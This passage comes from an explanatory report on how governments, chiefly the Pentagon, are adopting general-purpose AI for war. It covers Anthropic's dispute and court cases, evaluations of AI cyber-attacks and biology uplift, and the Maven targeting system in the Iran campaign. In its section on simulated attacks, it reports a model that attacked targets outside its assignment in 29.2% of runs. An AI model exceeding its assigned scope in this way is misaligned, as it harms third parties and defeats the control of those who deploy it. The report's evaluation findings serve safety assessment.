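| November 2024 | Meta | Opened Llama to US national security agencies and their contractors |
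| February 2025 | Google | Dropped its promises on weapons and surveillance |
| June–July 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI | Each took a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million |

No court or statute forced any of these changes. Google's executives argued that democracies should lead in AI. OpenAI's statement on national security, as summarised by MINT Lab, emphasised cyber defence, translation, logistics and protecting civilians. The companies also had commercial reasons. A $200 million contract is small for any of them, but a place inside the government may be worth more.

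In December 2025 the Pentagon launched GenAI.mil, which gave all military personnel access to Google's Gemini. *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform* (Arroyo, 2025) describes the platform as a service for tasks such as research and writing documents, approved for sensitive but unclassified information. Most of these uses aren't weaponisation, but the platform puts a frontier model on military networks, and adding a more dangerous use later takes much less effort than the first installation.

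Staff objections have continued. In March 2026, employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting Anthropic against the Pentagon, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Both companies continued to sell to the Pentagon.

### "Any lawful use"

A company willing to sell AI to the military can still restrict how it is used. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, now titled Secretary of War, sought to remove such restrictions in a strategy memorandum issued on 9 January 2026 (Department of War, 2026). He ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, or by early July. He also wrote that the department must use models free from usage policies that might limit lawful military applications. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's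 Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes the memorandum as one of three coordinated memoranda, which Hegseth followed with a speech three days later.

The memorandum calls for an "AI-first" force and names seven pace-setting projects. One would develop AI agents for everything from campaign planning to "kill chain execution", the steps from finding a target to attacking it. Another would turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". GenAI.mil would offer leading models to three million people at every level of classification. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" could waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth judged that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment".

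The memorandum's unclassified text does not mention AGI. Hegseth justified the programme by a race to adopt AI, so the memorandum is good evidence that the United States is arming with today's systems but weak evidence that it is doing so because it expects AGI. However, Hegseth also ordered his AI office to arrange for the latest models to reach the forces within 30 days of their public release. If a laboratory released AGI under such an arrangement, the Pentagon could have it within a month without any new decision to militarise it. The order would not cover AGI that a laboratory kept for its own use.

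"Lawful" use also covers a wide range of uses, since American law has no general ban on autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but the Pentagon can rewrite its directives. A company that accepts the clause is trusting Congress, the courts and the department's lawyers to set the limits. Hegseth's supporters would say this is right, because voters can remove a president but not a chief executive.

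### Anthropic's refusal

The Pentagon and Anthropic began arguing about this clause before the memorandum. In autumn 2025 they discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop all its restrictions. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic gave up most of them but insisted that Claude not be used for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. Both limits had applied from the start, including during the 18-month vetting after which the Pentagon granted the company a Top Secret facility clearance.

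Anthropic said that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given the harm a mistake could do. It also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address, so "lawful" was too weak a limit. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company was describing how its models fail, not second-guessing the military's expertise. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

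On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", called the company's concerns "understandable", and said that other vendors had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. Then he set a deadline of 5 p.m. on 27 February. If Anthropic still refused, he would treat it as a danger to national security, declaring it a supply-chain risk and cutting it off from the Pentagon and its partners. Or he might treat it as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, to make it supply Claude without restrictions.

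Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving departments like the Pentagon six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He accused the company of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations.

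On 3 March Hegseth signed formal designations under two procurement laws. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies were already removing Claude, and the agency that looks after American nuclear weapons had told its teams to pause work that used it.

### The Pentagon's case

Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, gave the Pentagon's reasons in a memorandum dated 2 March. He wrote that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war, and that the Pentagon would be relying on a "black box" with a hostile owner. He thought the risk had grown as Anthropic demanded terms stricter than the law, sought an "approval role" in operations, and argued its case in the press. He added that Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use of Claude during active military operations.

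He later explained to the court what he meant by an approval role. He said Anthropic's leaders had told him at a meeting on 4 December 2025 that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time for an exception to either limit. This is the strongest part of the Pentagon's case, because a commander facing incoming missiles can't wait for a company to answer the phone. But the call would have been needed only for the two forbidden uses, and the Pentagon could have bought a different model for those.

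The complaint that Anthropic questioned an operation has weaker support. It rested on a remark by an unnamed Anthropic executive to a software supplier, and Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

### How the courts ruled

Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March because the two procurement laws require challenges to be filed in different courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin suspended the measures on 26 March. Her injunction did not require the Pentagon to use Claude, and Lin (2026) noted that the Pentagon could still change suppliers by lawful means. In Washington, the Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit refused a similar request on 8 April, while the United States was at war with Iran. It weighed the financial harm to one company against having judges manage how the military gets "vital AI technology during an active military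 conflict" (quoted by the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse). A government that took over an AGI project in wartime could expect judges to be just as cautious.

The final rulings also went in opposite directions.

| | Federal court in San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 27 August 2026 | 25 September 2026 |
| Law | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713, part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
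| Who must pose the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Was the designation retaliation for criticism? | Yes | No |
| Outcome | Anthropic won a permanent injunction | The Pentagon may exclude Anthropic from its contracts |

Lin found the government's evidence slim. Its lawyers had dropped the claim that Anthropic could access a deployed model and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box AI, leaving "trust" as the government's remaining argument. She concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for its criticism, violating the First Amendment, and had denied it a fair hearing beforehand. She also ruled that the law gave Hegseth no power to make every military contractor boycott the company.

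The government's own behaviour counted against it. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Amodei new contract language and wrote that "we are very close here". In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, a new model with strong cyber abilities, and, according to news reports cited in Lin's ruling, the National Security Agency was starting to use it.

The D.C. Circuit's majority read its statute more broadly. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the majority asked only whether Hegseth's conclusion was reasonable. Those judges pointed to the refusals at the health agency and to Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Lives could be lost if a model refused to cooperate in battle, and in their view it did not matter whether the developer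 meant any harm. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought this statute also required malice.

According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority held that the way Anthropic trained Claude could constrain operations, whether or not Anthropic could access the deployed model. The majority also found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic rejected a contract term, not because of its public advocacy. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) adds that the majority relied on Anthropic's theoretical ability to push out updates. That is hard to reconcile with Lin's finding that each new model must pass the Pentagon's tests before it replaces the old one.

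The concern about refusals in battle is legitimate, because an army should not depend on a machine that might stop helping halfway through a rescue. But that is a reason to test the model thoroughly or buy another, and both courts' reasoning left the Pentagon free to do either. The broader power matters for AGI because it also reaches contractors. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* says a law traditionally aimed at hostile or compromised suppliers may now apply to any American company whose restrictions conflict with what the government wants to do.

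Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes the company's complaint that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request. According to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, they argued in their brief that Hegseth had announced his conclusion before finding reasons for it, and that companies would now hesitate to build in safeguards.

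A think tank aligned with Trump sided with the Pentagon and cited Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of frontier AI, as Foretek reported in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* (2026). On 18 November, the government told the court that the case raised no legal question broad enough to justify a rehearing, according to Foretek's *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (2026). The request for a rehearing was still pending two days later. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the court to grant the request because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

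At the start of December, therefore, one designation of Anthropic had been struck down and the other was in force. Contractors have to remove Claude from Pentagon work when a contracting officer tells them to in writing, but they may use it elsewhere.

### How much pressure procurement can apply

The dispute shows that a government can threaten a company with far more than the loss of a contract. Anthropic's agreement was worth at most $200 million over two years, or about $100 million a year. The company estimated that the full set of measures would cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", at least 20 times the contract's annual value. Nearly all of that pressure came from the attempt to scare off Anthropic's other customers, which Lin's injunction blocks.

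Even so, Anthropic did not give in. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break, with what the two sides called a "safety layer". Amodei dismissed this as "safety theater" in a memo to his staff that later leaked. The Pentagon could do without one supplier because it had others of similar quality.

The government might not have that choice with AGI. If one laboratory were well ahead, excluding it would hurt the government more than the company, and the talks about Mythos suggest that officials already feel some of this pressure. The government would then have more reason to compel a company than to blacklist it. Hegseth's second threat may therefore be a better guide to what would happen with AGI than the one he carried out.

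### Legal orders

The Defense Production Act lets the president require companies to accept national defence contracts and put that work ahead of other orders. President Biden used the act in October 2023 to order laboratories to report on their largest training runs, and President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. No president has used the act to force a laboratory to hand over a model.

The act's reach is uncertain. Under the government's regulations, a company may reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale or if it does not supply the item. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was a regular term. The government could have answered that Anthropic had already loosened the policy for the Pentagon, which showed it was negotiable. An order to retrain Claude to guide weapons would raise a harder question, because a company cannot be said to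 supply a model that does not exist yet. A court might also see such an order as compelled speech, although nobody has tested that argument.

Secrecy law is of limited use to a government that wants a civilian model for military purposes. Under the Invention Secrecy Act, officials can forbid an inventor to publish a patent application, and thousands of such orders are in force. But laboratories keep their weights and methods as trade secrets and have no need to patent them. The Atomic Energy Act goes further because it restricts information about nuclear weapon design even if a private person worked it out. If a model could design a warhead, the government might claim control over that knowledge, but neither act would automatically let it use the rest of the model.

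Export controls can stop a company from sending a model abroad, and sometimes from showing it to foreign employees. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule requiring licences to export the weights of the most powerful closed models. It withdrew the rule in May, before companies had to comply. Such a rule could leave the American government and its allies as a laboratory's only permitted military customers, though it cannot make the laboratory sell to the Pentagon.

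Outright seizure has the worst legal record. In 1952, during the Korean War, President Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike, and the Supreme Court ruled that he had no authority to do so. Congress could grant that authority by law, but the government would have to compensate the owners, and a leading laboratory could be enormously expensive.

When Truman seized the steel mills in 1952, the workers knew how to make steel under any owner. A government can seize an AI laboratory's servers, but it can't order the researchers to stay and improve the model, and many of them might leave. With today's systems, the government would then be left with a model that gradually fell behind. An AGI that could do AI research would remove much of that problem, so seizure would become more attractive when the system matters most.

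### A government AGI programme

The best-known proposal for a state programme is the "Manhattan Project-like" effort that the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended in November 2024. The Commission wanted multi-year contracts for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and the Defense Production Act's highest priority rating for the equipment they need. It did not ask for secret federal laboratories like those of the original Manhattan Project.

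On those terms, the companies would do the work, and the government would pay for it and set the aim. Whoever signs the contracts would then decide what the finished system may do. The Commission said little about that, or about how to keep the system under control.

Jeremie and Edouard Harris made a related proposal in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). According to MINT Lab, they want a government-backed project because today's laboratories are too exposed to spies and saboteurs. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher, agrees with Rendall and colleagues that the race with China is largely a Western narrative, and he warns that governments could make it real by acting on it. The security concern remains even if he is right, because spies would want the weights with or without a race, but security can be improved without a state programme owning the result.

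Congress has not taken up the Commission's much larger proposal, but it has given the Pentagon a legal duty to think about AGI. The defence act for fiscal 2026, which Trump signed in December 2025, told the Pentagon to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by April 2026. The committee must forecast the path of advanced AI, including systems that approach or reach AGI, examine what adversaries are doing, and propose how the Pentagon should adopt and oversee such systems. It must report to Congress in early 2027.

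Trump's Genesis Mission, launched in November 2025, is in practice closer to a state-run programme. It combines AI from private companies with computers and scientific data from the laboratories of the Energy Department, which also designs America's nuclear weapons. The mission is mainly about science, but Hegseth promised in his January memorandum to support the platform the mission is building and to use it for the armed forces.

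The agreements of autumn 2026 are more about supervising companies than arming the state. On 29 September, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, as the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so it cannot oblige any company to give the military access. Anthropic signed it four days after losing to the Pentagon in Washington.

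On 4 October Trump named Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead a "Super Intelligence Force", according to Gizmodo's *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New 'Super Intelligence' Czar* (2026). The choice of an intelligence chief suggests that the White House sees AI companies partly as a security matter. It could also make a later government takeover easier, because the officials carrying it out would already know the companies well. That is speculation so far, and neither creating the force nor appointing Clayton amounts to taking over a civilian project.

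### Civilian AI and the Chinese military

China has tried to connect its companies and its military in advance. Its policy of military-civil fusion, which Xi Jinping raised to a national strategy in the mid-2010s, aims to let civilian and military organisations share research, staff and equipment. In 2017 Xi became head of a commission to oversee the policy, and that year's national AI plan called for applying it to AI. Officials have used the phrase "military-civil fusion" less in public since the United States began to cite the policy as grounds for sanctions, but the aim remains.

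The policy uses some of the same tools as the Pentagon, including ordinary procurement. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology studied 2,857 AI-related contract notices that the Chinese military published in 2023 and 2024. Of the 338 organisations that won at least two of the contracts, nearly three quarters were companies outside the traditional defence industry that reported no state ownership. This is good evidence that private firms sell to the military, but it does not show that anyone forced them to, and public notices leave out the most secret work.

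The state can compel companies to help more easily in China because their legal duties are broad. Article 7 of the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires every organisation and citizen to support and cooperate with intelligence work in accordance with the law. Other statutes require network operators to help the security services and allow the state to requisition civilian resources in a mobilisation. Some lawyers think that foreigners read too much into Article 7, which is vaguely worded and accompanied by a promise to protect legal rights. The wording may matter less than the courts, since a Chinese company could hardly sue the defence ministry and win a permanent injunction within months.

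Chinese companies have reasons to avoid working with the army. American sanctions can cut a firm off from advanced chips and foreign customers, which matters to a laboratory that wants to build AGI. The Chinese government also needs these firms for economic growth, and controlling them too tightly could drive away their staff. Military-civil fusion has also faced ordinary obstacles, such as state-owned arms makers that don't want new competitors.

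Open models avoid much of this friction, as ChatBIT's makers found with Llama. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, has published the weights of its leading models since early 2025 under licences that allow almost any use. Reuters reported in October 2025 that the state arms maker Norinco had presented a military vehicle in February that, according to the company, used DeepSeek to drive itself. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said that their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, compared with 48 hours for human planners. These figures come from the system's developers and do not measure the quality of the plans.

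Outsiders can learn little about a company from military use of a model it has released publicly. An American official told Reuters in June 2025 that DeepSeek had willingly supported China's military and intelligence services, but published no proof. Norinco could have downloaded the model's weights without asking DeepSeek. If DeepSeek built AGI and kept it closed, the army would need the company's help, and foreign governments would learn much more from how the army got that help. No leading Chinese laboratory has publicly refused the army as Anthropic refused the Pentagon, so it is hard to tell whether the laboratories agree with the army's aims or can't safely refuse.

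## What general-purpose models already do in tests and in war

If the models that companies sell to programmers and office workers already had military value, a government would need to change little to use them in war. Controlled tests can isolate what a model contributes, but only in a simplified setting. In a real war, thousands of people and weapons also affect the result, so it is hard to tell how much the model did.

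### Attacks on simulated networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network and told AI agents to take it over. The full attack has 32 steps, which AISI has estimated would take a human expert 14 to 20 hours. Its researchers published their first results in March 2026, in *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, and added results for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April. They limited the number of tokens, or fragments of text, that each agent could read or write.

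| Model | Token limit | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | About 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 attempts |

Newer models got further, and the same model also got further with ten times as many tokens, which costs money but requires no skill. Anthropic said it had not trained Mythos Preview specifically for hacking and attributed its hacking ability to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently. A customer who wanted the model only to repair software would therefore have got much of the same hacking ability. In May AISI reported that a later version of the model completed the whole attack in six out of ten attempts.

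Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. With three successes, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 7% to 65%.

The simulated network also had no defenders watching it, and agents faced no penalty for setting off alarms. This matters in a long attack because small drops in the chance of success at each step compound. If the 32 steps were independent and equally hard, a 30% chance of completing them all would correspond to about a 96% chance at each one. Defenders who cut that to 90% would reduce the chance of finishing to about 3% (0.9³²). Real agents can often retry a failed step or find a way around it, but every retry gives defenders another chance to notice the attack.

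AISI also built a seven-step attack on the control system of a simulated industrial plant. In March, the best agents completed fewer than 1.5 steps on average. Two months later, the newer Mythos Preview completed all seven in three out of ten attempts. Damage to a real plant would also depend on safety valves, manual controls and the engineers on duty.

On 1 September 2026 OpenAI named GPT-6 Astra its first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the highest level in the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Under OpenAI's 2025 definition, a Critical model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general instruction. OpenAI had first treated a model as High, the level below, seven months earlier. The version of Astra on general sale refuses advanced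 hacking requests, and OpenAI limited the full capabilities to a small group of testers.

The classification is OpenAI's own judgment, and the company uses it to decide which safeguards a model needs. It does not cover other things a military commander would want to know, such as whether an attack will work on a chosen day and how quickly the victim will recover.

The general would also want the model to attack only its assigned targets. In September, AISI reported that an early version of Astra, tested with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, completed an attack on simulated targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs. A cyberweapon that attacks targets outside its assignment could bring a neutral country into a war.

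According to MINT Lab's summary of their 2025 paper, Dubber and Lazar argued that AI could already support every stage of a cyber operation, so armies needed only to connect the pieces. They inferred that rules covering only the largest training runs might miss the danger. AISI's later results make the argument more convincing for poorly defended networks. But connecting the pieces also means getting into a particular enemy's systems, keeping that access secret and timing the attack to fit everyone else's plans, and none of these tests covered this.

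### A biology trial with 153 novices

Results in laboratory biology have been weaker, at least with older models. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues, February 2026) describes a randomised trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience. Two groups attempted laboratory tasks that together modelled the work of producing a virus, one with help from language models and the other with the internet alone.

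The main measure was how many people completed the core sequence of tasks. In the group with language models, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) did so, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant.

So few people finished in either group that the trial could have missed a real benefit from the models. By a standard formula, a trial would need about 640 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting even a doubling of the 6.6% rate. The group with language models did better on four of the five tasks. A later analysis of the pooled data estimated that the models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. The trial used models from mid-2025, so it cannot rule out a larger effect from newer ones.

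The result is more relevant to terrorism than to armies, because a state weapons programme would hire trained biologists. A model that cannot help a beginner fix a failed experiment might still save an expert months of reading. A laboratory that succeeded would then have to produce, store and deliver a weapon, and the trial did not measure those steps.

### How the Maven Smart System works

The Maven Smart System is the best-documented case of a general-purpose model helping to select targets in a war. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017. The project develops software that detects objects in pictures and video, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The Maven Smart System is a larger platform that the data company Palantir built under a $1.3 billion contract. In Democracy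 Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*, Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book about Maven, compares the system to "Google Earth for war", with white dots that show what is at each place and whether it is friendly.

Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) gives the most detailed account of what the platform does:

1. It combines satellite pictures, drone video, radar readings and intercepted signals in one display.
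2. Its software classifies possible targets.
3. Claude helps to rank the targets by strategic importance.
4. The system recommends weapons and assembles "strike packages", the plans for attacking particular targets, along with a draft legal justification for each strike.
5. According to the military, a human then decides whether to attack.

General-purpose AI therefore joins the process after older, narrower software has found something to examine. Claude reads large amounts of material for Maven, organises it and drafts documents, much as it does for a law firm. This similarity helps explain why it was adapted for military use so quickly. Palantir and Anthropic announced their partnership with American defence and intelligence agencies in November 2024, and Claude was part of a targeting system in a major war less than 16 months later.

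Trump had ordered agencies to drop Claude the day before the war began, but the Pentagon was still using it during the six-month phase-out.

Maven's detection software is less impressive than the platform's speed. Military Times, citing Defense Department data, reports that the software identifies objects correctly about 60% of the time. Bloomberg reported a similar figure in 2024 and said that soldiers identified tanks correctly 84% of the time. Those tests predate the war, and Palantir and the Pentagon may have improved the software since. But if Claude receives a list with many misidentified objects, it cannot correct the errors when nothing in the accompanying data reveals them.

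### The air campaign against Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. They struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). The Trump administration counted 11,000 by the 32nd day. The Washington Post reported that Maven generated hundreds of strike coordinates on the first day, but nobody has published what share of all the targets came from Maven.

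Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the campaign as head of US Central Command, said in March that AI helped leaders to "make smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", but he gave no measurements. Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 invasion of Iraq had taken 50 to 100 people six months, while one person had planned twice as many for the Iran war in two weeks.

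If Sankar's figures are right, each planner was at least 1,300 times as productive as before but had very little time to think about each target. A person who works 12 hours a day for two weeks has about 10,000 minutes, or five minutes for each of 2,000 targets. Other people may have checked the targets before or afterwards. Sankar has an obvious commercial reason to make his product sound good, but people familiar with the Pentagon's review of the school strike also described work shrinking from hours to minutes, which suggests that the speed-up was real even if his numbers are too high.

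Speed did not bring a quick victory. By July Cooper had told officials in Washington that the list of targets "had been mostly exhausted", according to Axios's sources. In late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, and few oil tankers were risking the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former American official now at the Carnegie Endowment, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory. Alex Weisiger's doubts about superintelligence apply here too, because destroying what a government owns does not make it accept the attacker's terms.

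The campaign also used up weapons that AI could not replace. Faster targeting uses up a stockpile sooner unless factories also speed up production. A separate GAO review found that the Pentagon has no overall plan to end its long-running munitions shortage and no office in charge of the effort, according to the Ukrainian news outlet Інше ТВ's *Пентагон за Ґегсета не здатний до комплексного планування і ефективного використання мільярдів* (2026). The war made the shortage worse. GAO also found that the Pentagon had not regularly checked its central ammunition records against those of the armed services, so planners could not be sure what would be available in a conflict.

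### The strike on the school in Minab

On the first day of the war, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Published death tolls range from about 150 to more than 170, and most of the dead were children. The school was less than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, on land that had once been part of the same compound.

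Many people blamed AI at once. The evidence for the different claims varies a lot:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The United States fired the missiles | Weapons analysts identified fragments of a Tomahawk, which Iran does not have. American officials confirmed it to reporters, though the administration first blamed Iran and has not publicly accepted responsibility |
| The site was visibly a school | Commercial satellite images show dividing walls by 2017 and a football pitch in 2018. The school also had a website |
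| The military's records were out of date | Officials who knew of the Pentagon's unpublished review said so anonymously |
| Staff relied too heavily on Maven | The same kind of anonymous source. Palantir says no evidence shows that its software was at fault |
| An AI system chose the school by itself | No published evidence |

Most of what outsiders know about the Pentagon's review comes from a Bloomberg investigation that other outlets have retold. Some analysts noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database, according to NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*. The database kept listing the site as a military facility. The New York Times reported in June that targeting officials had used seven-year-old pictures that did not show the school.

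This sort of error can happen without AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade because officials relied on databases and maps that did not show its current location. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, thought the Minab strike looked like an attack on coordinates that someone had supplied, though he had no inside knowledge. Former American military officials also told Semafor that humans were to blame.

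AI may have made the old error harder to catch. Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, but Palantir says it is not responsible for finding such problems. Each side could therefore assume the other was checking. The Pentagon had also cut the teams that study where civilians are, and nobody from them reviewed the site, according to Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike*. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that such deaths often come from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI can speed up this type of error if it simply copies existing military tasks.

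Even a good process makes more mistakes as the number of targets grows. If 99% of targets are correct, ten out of 1,000 are wrong, or 130 out of 13,000. Less time to review each target would lower that accuracy rate.

After the strike, Palantir added a tool to Maven that rechecks the intelligence behind a target for reasons to reject it. A person familiar with the tool told Bloomberg that it had already found some anomalies. If so, the same technology might have helped to prevent the strike had anyone asked for it sooner, but Lewis says that armies rarely ask for it.

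A UN-backed fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime at Minab by launching an indiscriminate attack. It reached the same conclusion about a strike in Lamerd that killed 22 people. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, which received the mission's report, and said only Iran had committed war crimes. As of late November, the Pentagon had not published its own findings. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that nothing reported so far shows AI deciding on its own to attack a school. Only the full investigation could settle how far the staff questioned the system's suggestions.

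### What the Pentagon is building

Most American service members who use a general-purpose model at work use it for office tasks, through the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform. Soon after launching the platform with Google's Gemini, the Pentagon announced that it would add models from xAI and OpenAI. It said that more than a million people had used the platform within about two months. The figure is evidence of strong demand, but it includes people who used the platform only for minor tasks, such as getting help with an email.

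On 30 September 2026 Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, or AutoWarCom, which would bring autonomous and robotic systems into every part of the armed forces. A four-star officer would lead it, with powers similar to those of an armed service, according to Military Times' *Hegseth announces new four-star command for autonomous warfare* (2026). The Pentagon wants to launch it by October 2027 but needs approval from Congress, according to Weeks's *Pentagon Announces Plan To Launch ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’ To Leverage ‘Super Intelligence’* (2026).

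In the meantime, soldiers, engineers and companies will work together on new systems under Project Agincourt and test them in realistic exercises and, when possible, in combat. Hegseth wants many cheap machines alongside fewer sophisticated weapons, a mix the RAND drone model described earlier also supports.

Hegseth said in the speech that cheap computing, "superintelligence" and commercial manufacturing had spread low-cost precision weapons, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. These weapons already exist, so they cannot have come from superintelligence in the older sense, and Hegseth was speaking the day after Trump's order renaming AI. He presented the command as a response to the pace of change on the battlefield, especially in Ukraine. Like his January memorandum, the command is therefore weak evidence that the expectation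 of AGI is driving the build-up.

GAO's October report shows how varied military AI is. The Pentagon reported 378 uses of AI as of February 2026, and GAO examined ten projects in detail. Report's *Pentaqon süni intellekti zirehli texnikaya və dəniz dronlarına inteqrasiya etməyi planlaşdırır* (2026), from an Azerbaijani news agency, describes several of them:

- The Army plans sensors for its future XM30 combat vehicle that detect and follow enemy drones.
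- The Navy is adding automatic target recognition to unmanned vessels.
- Special Operations Command is developing a system called CHAOS, which would let air and sea drones from different manufacturers work together.
- Cyber Command and Johns Hopkins University are building AI agents for cyber operations, with a large language model that brings information from many sources into one interface.
- The Marine Corps is testing a network of AI agents for battalions and smaller units that lose contact with headquarters.

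Cyber Command's project clearly relies on a general-purpose model, and the Marine Corps' agents may too. Automatic target recognition, which Report calls the military's main priority, can run on software built only for that task. An army with many AI projects is therefore not necessarily ready to use AGI in each of them.

GAO also asked an official from each of the ten projects about the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in the field, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). That may be reassuring, since a careful team should find some. More worryingly, four said their project's requirements did not align with the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment. Most had taken at least the first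 steps toward following the principles, and some projects were at an early stage.

The office that oversees these principles had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and in April the Pentagon had not completed 29 of the 64 tasks in its plan for responsible AI, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (2026). The council that shares advice between departments did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations on both problems but had not carried them out by 22 October. If the Pentagon adopted a much more capable model at the same speed, the people responsible for checking that model would already be well behind on their existing work.

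### Ukraine, Israel and China

The largest body of evidence on drones comes from the war in Ukraine, where they cause about 70% of Russian casualties, by one estimate reported by Reuters. People fly most of these drones by remote control. AI helps mainly at the end of the flight, when image-recognition software can keep a drone on its target after jamming has cut the pilot's signal. In a 2025 study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kateryna Bondar reported that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%.

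Matviyuk is less enthusiastic about letting software find targets. He told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of them because the enemy camouflages everything. The two claims are compatible, because following a tank a pilot has already selected is much easier than spotting one under a net. Neither task needs a general-purpose model, and a small program that runs on a cheap drone may be the better choice.

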